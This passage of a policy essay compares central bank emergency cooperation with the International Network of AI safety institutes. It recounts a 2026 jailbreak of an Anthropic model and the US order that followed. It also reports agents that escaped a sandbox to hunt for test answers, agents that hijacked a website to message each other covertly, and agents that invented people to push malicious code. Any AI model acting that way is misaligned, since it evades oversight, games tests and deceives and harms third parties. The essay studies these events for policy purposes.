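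In April 2026, Bessent said that several countries in the Middle East and Asia had also requested swap lines, and in May the United Arab Emirates confirmed that it was in talks. Its officials wanted a line from the Fed itself, which its trade minister called "an elite matter", not a bailout. They had no agreement by mid-June, when researchers at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that political lending would drive countries away from the dollar. Their argument is plausible over several years, but in a panic a bank that owes dollars has to find them even if it dislikes the conditions.

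### The position in late 2026

Kevin Warsh, who had helped Bernanke work out emergency measures in 2008, succeeded Powell in 2026. Trump chose him expecting lower interest rates, according to Zawya's *Some at Fed may pencil in a hike. Most won't*. *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations in first meeting* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on 17 June that he had ordered a sweeping review of the Fed. His background suggests that he understands the swap lines well, but it does not show what he would do if the White House objected to one. In 2020, worry about its independence shaped how the Fed worked with the rest of the government, according to a Reuters report on transcripts released in January 2026.

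The clearest public request so far concerned the facility that the Fed kept after the pandemic to lend against American government bonds. On 31 July 2026 the Treasury and Japan's finance ministry bought yen together, their first joint purchase since 1998. Two days later Bessent wrote on X that the Fed should raise the facility's $60 billion limit per borrower, and Japan soon said it would use the facility to pay for further purchases. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026), a post on the blog Money, Banking and Financial Markets, objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control of the Fed's balance sheet. The objection is a good one, because the Fed built the facility to relieve dollar shortages and Bessent was asking it to help move an exchange rate.

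The ECB lends euros to other central banks through its own swap lines. Koroes (2026), in *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*, reported on 20 November that the ECB would review these lines, and that an official was "well aware" of their connection with wider use of the euro abroad. If more of the world's banks borrowed in euros, they would depend less on the Fed, but this would take many years.

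The five permanent dollar lines were still in place in October 2026 (Wang, 2026, *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank*). The FOMC is next due to renew them at its first meeting of 2027.

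## 2023 to 2026: what the network of AI safety institutes is and has done

Central banks have had a century to learn how to lend to one another quickly, while AI safety institutes have existed for three years and their network for two. In an emergency, the institutes can share information about AI models and what those models have done, but they have no money to lend.

In April 2023 the British government announced a task force to study the most advanced AI models, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). That November it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and turned the task force into the first AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent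 to cooperate on the science of AI safety. In November 2024 the institutes met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. India is not a member, although the members arranged to meet at its AI summit in February 2026.

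China's absence from the Network matters most. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download them, so even if the ten members agreed on a measure, models almost as capable as the best closed ones would remain available. It isn't obvious whom the Network could have invited. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign that the government was involved in it.

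### Who can give a company orders

Most of the institutes have no power to compel cooperation. The table covers the four bodies whose powers are clearest. The budgets are 2024 figures from Araujo and colleagues.

| Body | Place in government | Budget | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Directorate of the science and technology department | £100 million until 2030 | None |
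| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (United States) | Part of NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department | $10 million for 2024–25 | None |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Under the government's science and technology council | Unclear | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | Part of the European Commission | €46.5 million to set up | Can demand changes to a model and impose fines |

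Canada promised C$50 million for its institute, and Singapore put $37 million into the research centre that became its institute. The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024, and the British one had dozens of researchers.

Shepparton News reports that the British institute sees unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. A company that stopped sharing its models would not break any law. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the AI Act. Since August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it has been able to require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

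None of these bodies has the legal independence of a modern central bank. The AI Security Institute is part of a department run by a British minister, and in June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI what to work on. This need not make them slow. Most of the central banks that lent to Britain in November 1964 also answered to ministers, and they agreed within a day. But those banks controlled the money they lent, whereas an institute that finds a dangerous flaw has to persuade the company or another part of its government to act.

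### Tests, and a fix within one business day

The members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. A third exercise later in 2025 dealt with AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Singapore's institute led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain's AI Security Institute led a part on hacking. The members mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when evaluators test agents, and treated the scores as secondary. The AI Security Institute named participants from nine of the ten members, all except the United States.

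This was useful preparation, since two institutes can hardly compare results in an emergency if they measure different things. But it did not test how quickly they could work, because nobody gave them an unexpected problem and a deadline.

The American and British institutes have worked more closely with the companies. They jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In 2025 CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its user. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an unofficial summary of OpenAI's account, an attacker could take control of a user's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The demonstrated attack combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the model and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about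 them.

That is probably the best evidence that an institute without legal powers can get something done quickly. The company had every reason to agree and could make the repair itself, and no other country had to act. The British institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse was slower and more continuous. It began in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings and special versions of the models for the testers to attack.

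### What the bilateral agreements cover

The American and British institutes cooperate under a memorandum their governments signed in April 2024, which provides for joint tests, shared research and staff exchanges. Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May, and the American institute and the EU's AI Office opened a technical dialogue in July.

These are the kind of informal agreements Slaughter admired, and they were quick to make for the reasons she gave. They make it easy to share research methods and general findings. Unreleased models and confidential details about them are harder to share, because they belong to companies that choose which governments may see them. The memorandum also allows, but does not require, officials in London and Washington to call each other about a dangerous model.

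A swap line fixes in advance what each side hands over and when the other returns it. The institutes have not yet agreed, even in general terms, what to share about AI models. In February 2026 the members' list of open questions in their field included "What information should be shared, and what should not?" The Canadian institute later answered that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but should withhold details of dangerous capabilities and of jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. That advice is sensible for publication, but in an emergency other governments may need the details of a jailbreak.

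### Eight points of consensus and a manual

The February list came out of a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agreed on. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also state how uncertain their results are and allow for the possibility that safeguards work less well in some languages. Few experts would dispute these points, and the list was published about ten weeks after the meeting.

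In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*. It is a manual for outside organisations that test models with automatic grading, where software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It explains how to choose a test, get a model to perform as well as it can, and find errors in the results. It deliberately leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results.

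The Network published this manual twenty months after its founding. Basel II took five years, but the comparison favors the institutes, because banks had to obey Basel II and nobody has to follow the manual. In Schenk's terms, the members have cooperated but not yet coordinated. The early Basel Committee is a closer parallel. It settled for exchanging good practice after declining to build an early warning system, which the institutes never promised to build.

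### The new name and the members' reasons

At San Diego the members also renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The two leading institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

The UK government justified the change mostly in terms of trust and growth. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, calls trust in AI "a necessity", and the government argues that trust leads people to adopt the technology, which brings jobs and business. It adds that the science of testing has to keep up with AI.

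The United States was more open about pursuing its national interests. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions.

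Countries can cooperate quickly even when each has a stated national aim. The Fed was also serving American interests when it lent abroad within days in 2008. Quick cooperation depends on whether the members' interests coincide when something goes wrong. Their interests mostly coincide on measurement, which helps explain why they chose that subject for the network's new name. They coincide less on who may use a powerful model, as two members found out in June 2026.

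### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. In the weeks before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the British institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

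Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told senior officials in Washington. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

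Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence for any transfer of the models to a foreign person. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely authority for it. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. According to S&P Global (2026), an official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

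The government acted within three days of the model's release, and its order took effect at once. It could act that quickly because someone already had the power to do so, as the Fed did when it rescued AIG in a day. In this case, the power belonged to a minister, Lutnick. CAISI is part of his department and had tested the model's safeguards, but there is no public sign that it recommended the order.

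Allies learned of the decision when everyone else did. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the British government spent the weekend pressing the White House for an exemption. A source close to the president told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the EU had won an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. At the G7 summit that week, Mark Carney, by then Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against depending on a single provider.

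His comparison holds in one respect, because the United States has something that other countries can't produce quickly for themselves, as it did with dollars in 2008. But in 2008 foreign central bankers could telephone the Fed, which could decide alone. In June 2026 the British and American institutes knew each other and had worked on the same model, but neither could restore anyone's access, so Britain had to go through its prime minister.

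Anthropic met Commerce officials and the national cyber director on 15 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and CAISI had tested it. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

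The order may also have been a mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and its strained relations with the administration make it hard to tell how much the jailbreak itself mattered. Still, the institutes exist to answer technical questions such as whether a jailbreak gives an attacker anything new. Nothing public shows that the American government asked the Network this question, or that any member raised it with the others, during those 19 days.

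### Who told whom in July

The next emergency should have suited the institutes better, because it began in tests like their own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. From 9 to 13 July 2026, two agents running on OpenAI models carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. The agents escaped the closed test environment, or sandbox, through a previously unknown flaw and looked for the test answers in Hugging Face's database.

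| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which stops them and reports the attack to law enforcement |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its own tests and halts those on hacking; the Network's manual comes out |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents of its own |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations affected and its testing partner |
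| 28 July | The British institute finds that agents in one of its tests have targeted real people |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its incidents public |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say that both companies have briefed them |
| August | The British institute publishes its own incident |

It is still unclear who in the American government heard first. The National (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it contacted law enforcement once it noticed suspicious activity, but gives no date or agency. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation say that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after somebody had notified the FBI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. Both accounts could be true if the team discovered it after the FBI was notified. An anonymous source told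 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI briefed the administration before its announcement. The president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). None of these reports mentions CAISI.

Foo (2026) reported that European Commission officials said both companies had briefed them, but did not establish on which day. The companies had a legal reason to do so, because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Outsiders can't easily check how well this reporting works. In another case, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused website in the spring to pass messages to one another. A Commission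 spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had reported the incident but would not say when.

Members of the US Congress knew little more. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing.

### The British institute's own incident

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise used to test seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. The institute found no resulting harm. It stresses that nothing escaped from a sandbox, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also switched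 off the companies' filters against hacking.

The institute's security staff noticed odd traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the other affected parties. Passing a warning between organisations is harder than acting quickly on one's own computers, and the dates of those warnings are less encouraging.

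The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had published its account on the 21st. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on the 23rd, after seeing that Claude might have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by the 24th. The British institute was meanwhile testing Anthropic's strongest model with open internet access. An early call might have led the institute to pause, or at least to watch the runs live, but it might also have changed nothing, since the institute had allowed internet access deliberately and had not stopped after OpenAI's public warning. The institute concedes that it did not revisit its judgement of this risk quickly enough as models improved.

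No record shows whether anyone made such a call. The institute's published account mentions work with both companies only after the incident, and it does not mention the Network. The only joint action by governments that the institute mentions is an appeal for better security by the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

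The Network's own publication that month has a similar gap. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) presents the new manual and the members' plans following their meeting in Seoul. It came out on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but mentions no incident. The manual also leaves out the kind of test that had just gone wrong at OpenAI, though officials could hardly have rewritten it in two days, and they promised to turn to agents next.

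No public record shows that the Network played a part in either emergency. It issued no joint warning or common advice to evaluators and announced no shared pause in risky tests. By 31 July at least three members, the United States, the EU and Britain, each knew something about the incidents, but no document shows that they shared it through the Network. Its officials may well have talked in private. Much of what central bankers said to one another in 2008 became public only years later, in transcripts and interviews. But a private conversation is not a joint measure that takes effect, so the Network has no response time to compare with the central banks' three days in September 2008.

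### American tests first

Governments each responded to the incidents in their own way. In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It has not published the framework, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The British institute paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, it announced that it could resume most of its work (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). By then it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran.

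By then the British institute was having trouble getting new models to test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The institute was not among them, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to keep these from the British testers until American officials had finished their own tests, according to a *Politico* report cited in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

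A senior American official told *Politico* that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Anthropic had the British institute test Fable's safeguards before release, unless the American tests came first then too. Either way, the Network's coordinator now depends on another member's government for early access to the models it is supposed to test. A delay of a few weeks does little harm when the work is a manual on good practice, but in an emergency it could mean that the British testers are seeing the model for the first time.

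## What AI safety institutes would need in order to act in days

The Network's members have met several times since November 2024, and they agree on much about how to test a model. In finance, however, meetings and shared norms probably saved less time than standing arrangements and recent precedents did. In most of the fast cases, each central bank also had a tool it could use alone, the banks' interests aligned, and a central member was willing to act.

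| Condition | Central banks | The Network in late 2026 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Governors meet in Basel every two months | Members meet a few times a year at most | Partly present |
| Shared professional norms | Lend freely in a panic, against good collateral | Agreement on how to test, none on what to do about a bad result | Partly present |
| Legal independence | Most can lend without a minister's approval | No member has it | Missing |
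| Standing arrangements | Six central banks have had permanent swap lines since 2013 | Agreements that allow officials to share findings but do not oblige them to | Missing for emergencies |
| A tool each member can use alone | Each can create its own currency | All can test and warn, but among the main bodies only the EU's AI Office can give companies orders | Mostly missing |
| Interests that agree | Usually in a panic, seldom over common rules | On measurement, but not on access to powerful models | Disputed |
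| A central member willing to act | The Fed | The United States has the leading companies but puts its own tests first | Disputed |

More meetings would probably not make the Network much faster. The British and American institutes already knew each other when the order of June 2026 came, and that made no visible difference. The lack of an agreed remedy matters more. In 2008 Bernanke and King disagreed about what had caused the crisis, but both knew what a central bank does in a panic. The Network's members have not agreed what to try first when an institute finds that a model can help an attacker. Officials might ask for a repair, restrict who can use the model, or decide that attackers could already do as much without it.

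An institute would need a minister's permission, given in advance, to take specified steps when specified events occur. It could manage without legal independence, as most of the lenders of November 1964 did.

A tool that one party can use alone saves even more time. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes the WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. By that evening, an independent researcher had stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name, which he could do without anyone's agreement. OpenAI could also act alone in 2025, when it repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The institutes usually have to persuade someone else to act, so their speed depends on whether that party wants the same thing.

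Governments' interests will often align after an accident. No government gains when test agents escape and attack strangers' computers, so warning others is close to a pure coordination problem. Access to a powerful model is different, because a country can keep an advantage by refusing to share it. The United States holds most of the advantage, as it did with dollars, and it will probably act quickly against anything that threatens Americans. It is less clear whether it would act together with other members. If it did not, the others could do little about an American company, apart from what the EU can demand of firms that sell there.

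### What eleven laboratories did in a month

A network can act quickly even if all it does is measure. In March 2003 a severe new pneumonia, soon named SARS, was spreading through hospitals in Asia, and nobody knew the cause. On Saturday 15 March officials of the World Health Organization (WHO) began telephoning eleven leading laboratories to ask them to look for the cause together, and all of them agreed. The laboratories could only test samples and compare results, not quarantine patients or close airports.

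The laboratories began on Monday by listing their samples, then held a conference call every day. They posted microscope pictures, test methods and genetic sequences on a secure website. Members could use each other's data only for the joint project, and they needed the approval of the laboratory that produced a result before passing it on. They also kept their results separate from the official case counts so that they would not contradict any government's figures. Hughes (2004), in *The Impressive and Rapidly Expanding Knowledge Base on SARS*, describes normally competing groups talking several times a day.

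The sharing helped them drop a wrong answer quickly. On 18 March laboratories in Germany and Hong Kong reported signs of a different family of viruses, and attention turned to one member, human metapneumovirus. The Rotterdam laboratory that had discovered this virus sent a car to Frankfurt overnight to fetch samples, and by 21 March it had found none of the virus in them. The same day, scientists at Hong Kong University reported that they had grown an unknown virus from two patients. Patients' blood contained antibodies to it, but blood donated before the outbreak did not. On 23 March the American laboratory confirmed that the virus was a coronavirus. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) reports that laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta isolated it almost simultaneously, so nobody had to rely on a single team's result.

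Proving the cause took longer because some patients carried both viruses. Scientists in the Netherlands infected monkeys with each virus alone and with the two together, and found that the coronavirus by itself caused the full disease. WHO announced the result on 16 April. Its *SARS virus identified* (2003) reports that the network had by then grown to 13 laboratories in 10 countries.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
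|---|---|---|
| From the start of the outbreak to China's official report | 16 November 2002 to 11 February 2003 | 87 |
| From the report to the first calls to laboratories | 11 February to 15 March | 32 |
| From the calls to the announcement of the cause | 15 March to 16 April | 32 |

The laboratories accounted for about a fifth of the 151 days. Most of the rest passed before WHO was told of anything unusual to test. Heymann and Rodier (2004), in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*, recount that a Canadian monitoring system picked up news reports of influenza in China in late November. WHO asked the Chinese authorities about them on 5 and 11 December and received a detailed, reassuring reply describing ordinary influenza. The reply may well have been honest, since Guangdong province seems to have had two outbreaks at once. But in February the health bureau in Guangzhou,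 the provincial capital, told the press that an unusual pneumonia had been spreading in the city for more than a month. WHO's Beijing office had first heard of it the day before, in an email.

*Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes the delay to weak field investigation and laboratory testing in southern China as well as a lack of openness. *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* reports that autopsies had found chlamydia bacteria in several early patients, which misled the Chinese authorities, although another research group had evidence of a new coronavirus. Two Chinese laboratories joined the WHO network in early April, after the other laboratories had found the virus.

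WHO modelled the laboratory network partly on the worldwide influenza network it had run since 1947. The laboratories also worked alongside health authorities that could isolate patients and trace their contacts. These old methods contributed most to ending the outbreak by July. The new tests helped less at first, because one detected antibodies reliably only about 20 days after a patient fell ill and the others also had limitations.

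AI safety institutes could have used the same method in June 2026 to find out whether the jailbreak of Claude Fable gave attackers anything new. Several institutes could have tried the jailbreak on different models at the same time, and a few days would probably have been enough. But someone would have had to tell them the technique, and the companies would have had to let them test any unreleased models.

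### Reporting before anyone is hurt

After SARS, governments revised the international health rules. A country now has to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar list for AI. An incident would go to other governments at once if a model had helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone had stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or if a developer had lost control of a model.

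Current laws mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act counts an event as a serious incident only once it has caused harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts only if death, injury or property damage follows. A developer can detect the theft but can't see what the thief does with the weights, so by the time a report is required, the developer may have nothing to add. The one clear exception they found is in California, where companies must report a model that deceives its developer to escape control, even if no harm has occurred.

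They tried their own eight criteria on ten cases, some real and some adapted. Five cases warranted international coordination, two warranted a lesser alert, and three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, warranted neither. The criteria worked best on single, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, and less well on harm that accumulates, such as psychological damage to many chatbot users, where no single conversation looks serious enough to report. The institutes should probably start with severe events, because a list that covers everything would take years to agree on.

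### A common threshold, and what it would miss

Officials who receive a report still have to decide whether it is serious. The leading companies have each published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but in different terms. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn these thresholds into common minimums for hacking, biological weapons and AI systems that do AI research.

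For hacking, the researchers multiply the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a successful one does. Public estimates put worldwide cybercrime losses at roughly $500 billion a year, but most of the figures for what AI adds are the researchers' own guesses. For biological weapons, they conclude that nobody can yet set a defensible number, because no trusted test covers every stage of an attack. Wording is also a problem. Anthropic dropped hacking from its list of thresholds in February 2026.

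Anterola and colleagues' proposal for AI research is more practical. They suggest a minimum threshold that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could all accept: a model that makes progress at five or more times the usual rate for at least three months. OpenAI's policy refers to a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to twice the expected rate of progress, and Google DeepMind's only to a substantial acceleration. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, five times the usual rate produces 15 months of progress in three, a gain of 12 months. Anthropic's doubling produces the same gain over a year.

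To measure progress they use an index that combines many benchmarks. If a company's best model scores *C*₁ on one date and a later one scores *C*₂ after *d* days, the rate of progress in points per year is

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / *d* × 365.

They tested the method on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. It scored 161, against 145 for a model released 134 days earlier, a gain of 43.6 points a year. For the older trend, they used two Claude models released 357 days apart, which scored 122 and 138, a gain of 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the threshold of five. To reach the threshold, Mythos Preview would have needed to gain about 30 points instead of 16.

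The fivefold floor is useful because outsiders can calculate it from published scores. But a company could progress at twice its old rate for years without ever crossing it, although Anthropic's own policy treats that acceleration as a warning. Scores also lag, because a gain measures what earlier models helped to achieve, and the new model may already be speeding up work on the next one. A company could also delay a release to stay below the floor, and a sudden increase in computing power could raise the scores without any help from AI researchers. The institutes would therefore do better with two thresholds, a lower one for exchanging information and the fivefold one for joint action.

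### Plans filed in advance

With a shared threshold, officials know when to act but not what each of them will do. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about how different organisations would respond together if prevention failed. He proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and for each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans setting out what they would do, when, and with what resources. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. It could publish the scenarios and keep the plans confidential.

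Companies have reasons to refuse. Everyone benefits from a good response, but the company that slows down bears the losses, and a precise promise also weakens its position in later bargaining with regulators. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with easier regulation or access to public computing power, and make companies post bonds that they lose if they fail to act when their trigger occurs. The bonds are probably the most valuable part and the hardest to get. Without them, a plan is only a statement of intent, like the Fed's lending plan of September 2007.

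Governments need their own plans. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask which government abilities would be useful across many scenarios. Their scenarios cover AI-assisted hacking, biological attacks, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They object to preparing for whichever disaster seems most likely. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic as the top risk from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations for one did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

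In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 abilities. All but one would mostly be unavailable in time unless a government had prepared them. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. But when the researchers counted only abilities that could decide the outcome, containing a deployed model ranked first and mobilising institutions fell almost to nothing. This fits the financial record, where telephone calls helped only because somebody at the other end could lend. At most two people rated each ability, and the researchers call the ranking tentative. Still, their first recommendation, that each government decide before a crisis which body will lead in each type, would cost almost nothing.

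Chatham House suggests that the institutes in the Network host rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, and that governments draft emergency agreements in advance and set the conditions under which emergency powers would come into force. As an example of a draft that saved time, it cites an American-led amendment to the ozone treaty, which was ready years before countries agreed to it in 2016. It also rightly credits the fast response to the 2008 crisis to institutions that already existed, but the same institutions had been slow in 2007. Even with institutions and draft agreements in place, someone still has to decide to use them.

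### An invented case, day by day

In this hypothetical case, whose dates are rough estimates, an American company announces on day 0 that its models now do most of its AI research. Nobody has been harmed. Governments might want a joint 14-day hold, during which the company would neither release its newest model nor give it more computing power, and testers from the United States, Britain and the EU would check whether staff could still supervise the model's work.

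| Step | Present arrangements | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Days 0–10: each institute asks the company for details | Day 0: the company sends its figures to all three bodies |
| Agreeing on a measure | Days 10–31: officials argue about whether the claim is serious | Day 1: they check the figures against the threshold and choose the hold |
| Getting authority | Days 31–45: each body asks its political superiors | Day 2: the heads use powers they already hold |
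| Carrying it out | Days 45–59: lawyers settle the testers' access | Day 3: the hold begins and the testers log in |

Two of the slower figures have precedents. Ten days passed between OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 and the first public word that it had briefed the European Commission, and the ECB carried out its first dollar loan 14 days after the Fed's vote. The three weeks of argument and two weeks of seeking authority are guesses, and they may be too hopeful because they assume that the three governments will eventually act together. More likely, Washington would act on its own within days and tell its allies afterwards, or the governments would issue separate statements and the company would carry on.

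The faster version depends on three things the members do not have. Two of them are a common threshold and a signed agreement in which the company promises to notify the institutes and give a few named testers access. If the company's newest model scored 24 points more than the one it released 100 days earlier, that would be a gain of 87.6 points a year, or 5.4 times the company's earlier rate if that rate was similar to the older Claude trend. Officials can calculate this in a minute. The index can't show that the company's own models were doing the work, but officials can learn that from the company's announcement.

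The last requirement is delegated power, which would be the hardest to arrange. Britain's institute has no power over companies that it could delegate. The American order of June 2026 concerned foreigners' access to models, and the law it most likely relied on may not cover research inside an American company. The EU's powers may not cover a model that the company has never offered in Europe. A hold would therefore require the company's written consent or a new American law.

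On these assumptions, the prepared response takes three days instead of 59. If only one piece were missing, it would take 16 days without delegated power, 23 without a common threshold, and 26 without the signed agreement. These figures depend heavily on guesses, but each piece removes a different delay, so signing a notification agreement alone would leave the other delays in place.

### Secrecy, rivals and China

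Governments may refuse to share what they know, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to their own spies. There is no complete answer to this, but an early warning need not include the dangerous details. The SARS laboratories restricted what members could do with each other's data, and the Fed of the 1960s did not publish its partners' drawings. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can share scenarios drawn from published sources without having to declassify them. For the details themselves, Chatham House suggests building on groups that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes. That would be quicker, but it would leave out Japan, South Korea and Singapore, all members of the Network.

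A company whose models had taken over its research would not want competitors to know how, and a government might not want to slow down its national champion. The government's reluctance is close to Verdier's objection that regulators end up protecting their own industries. Anterola and colleagues reply that a common minimum reduces the pressure to cut corners, and they quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem". Their reply is only partly convincing, since a company can call for common rules and still gain by breaking them. A short hold is easier to accept than a permanent rule because it is less of a burden and everyone can see when it ends. But AI companies have far more money at stake than the SARS laboratories, which were competing for scientific credit.

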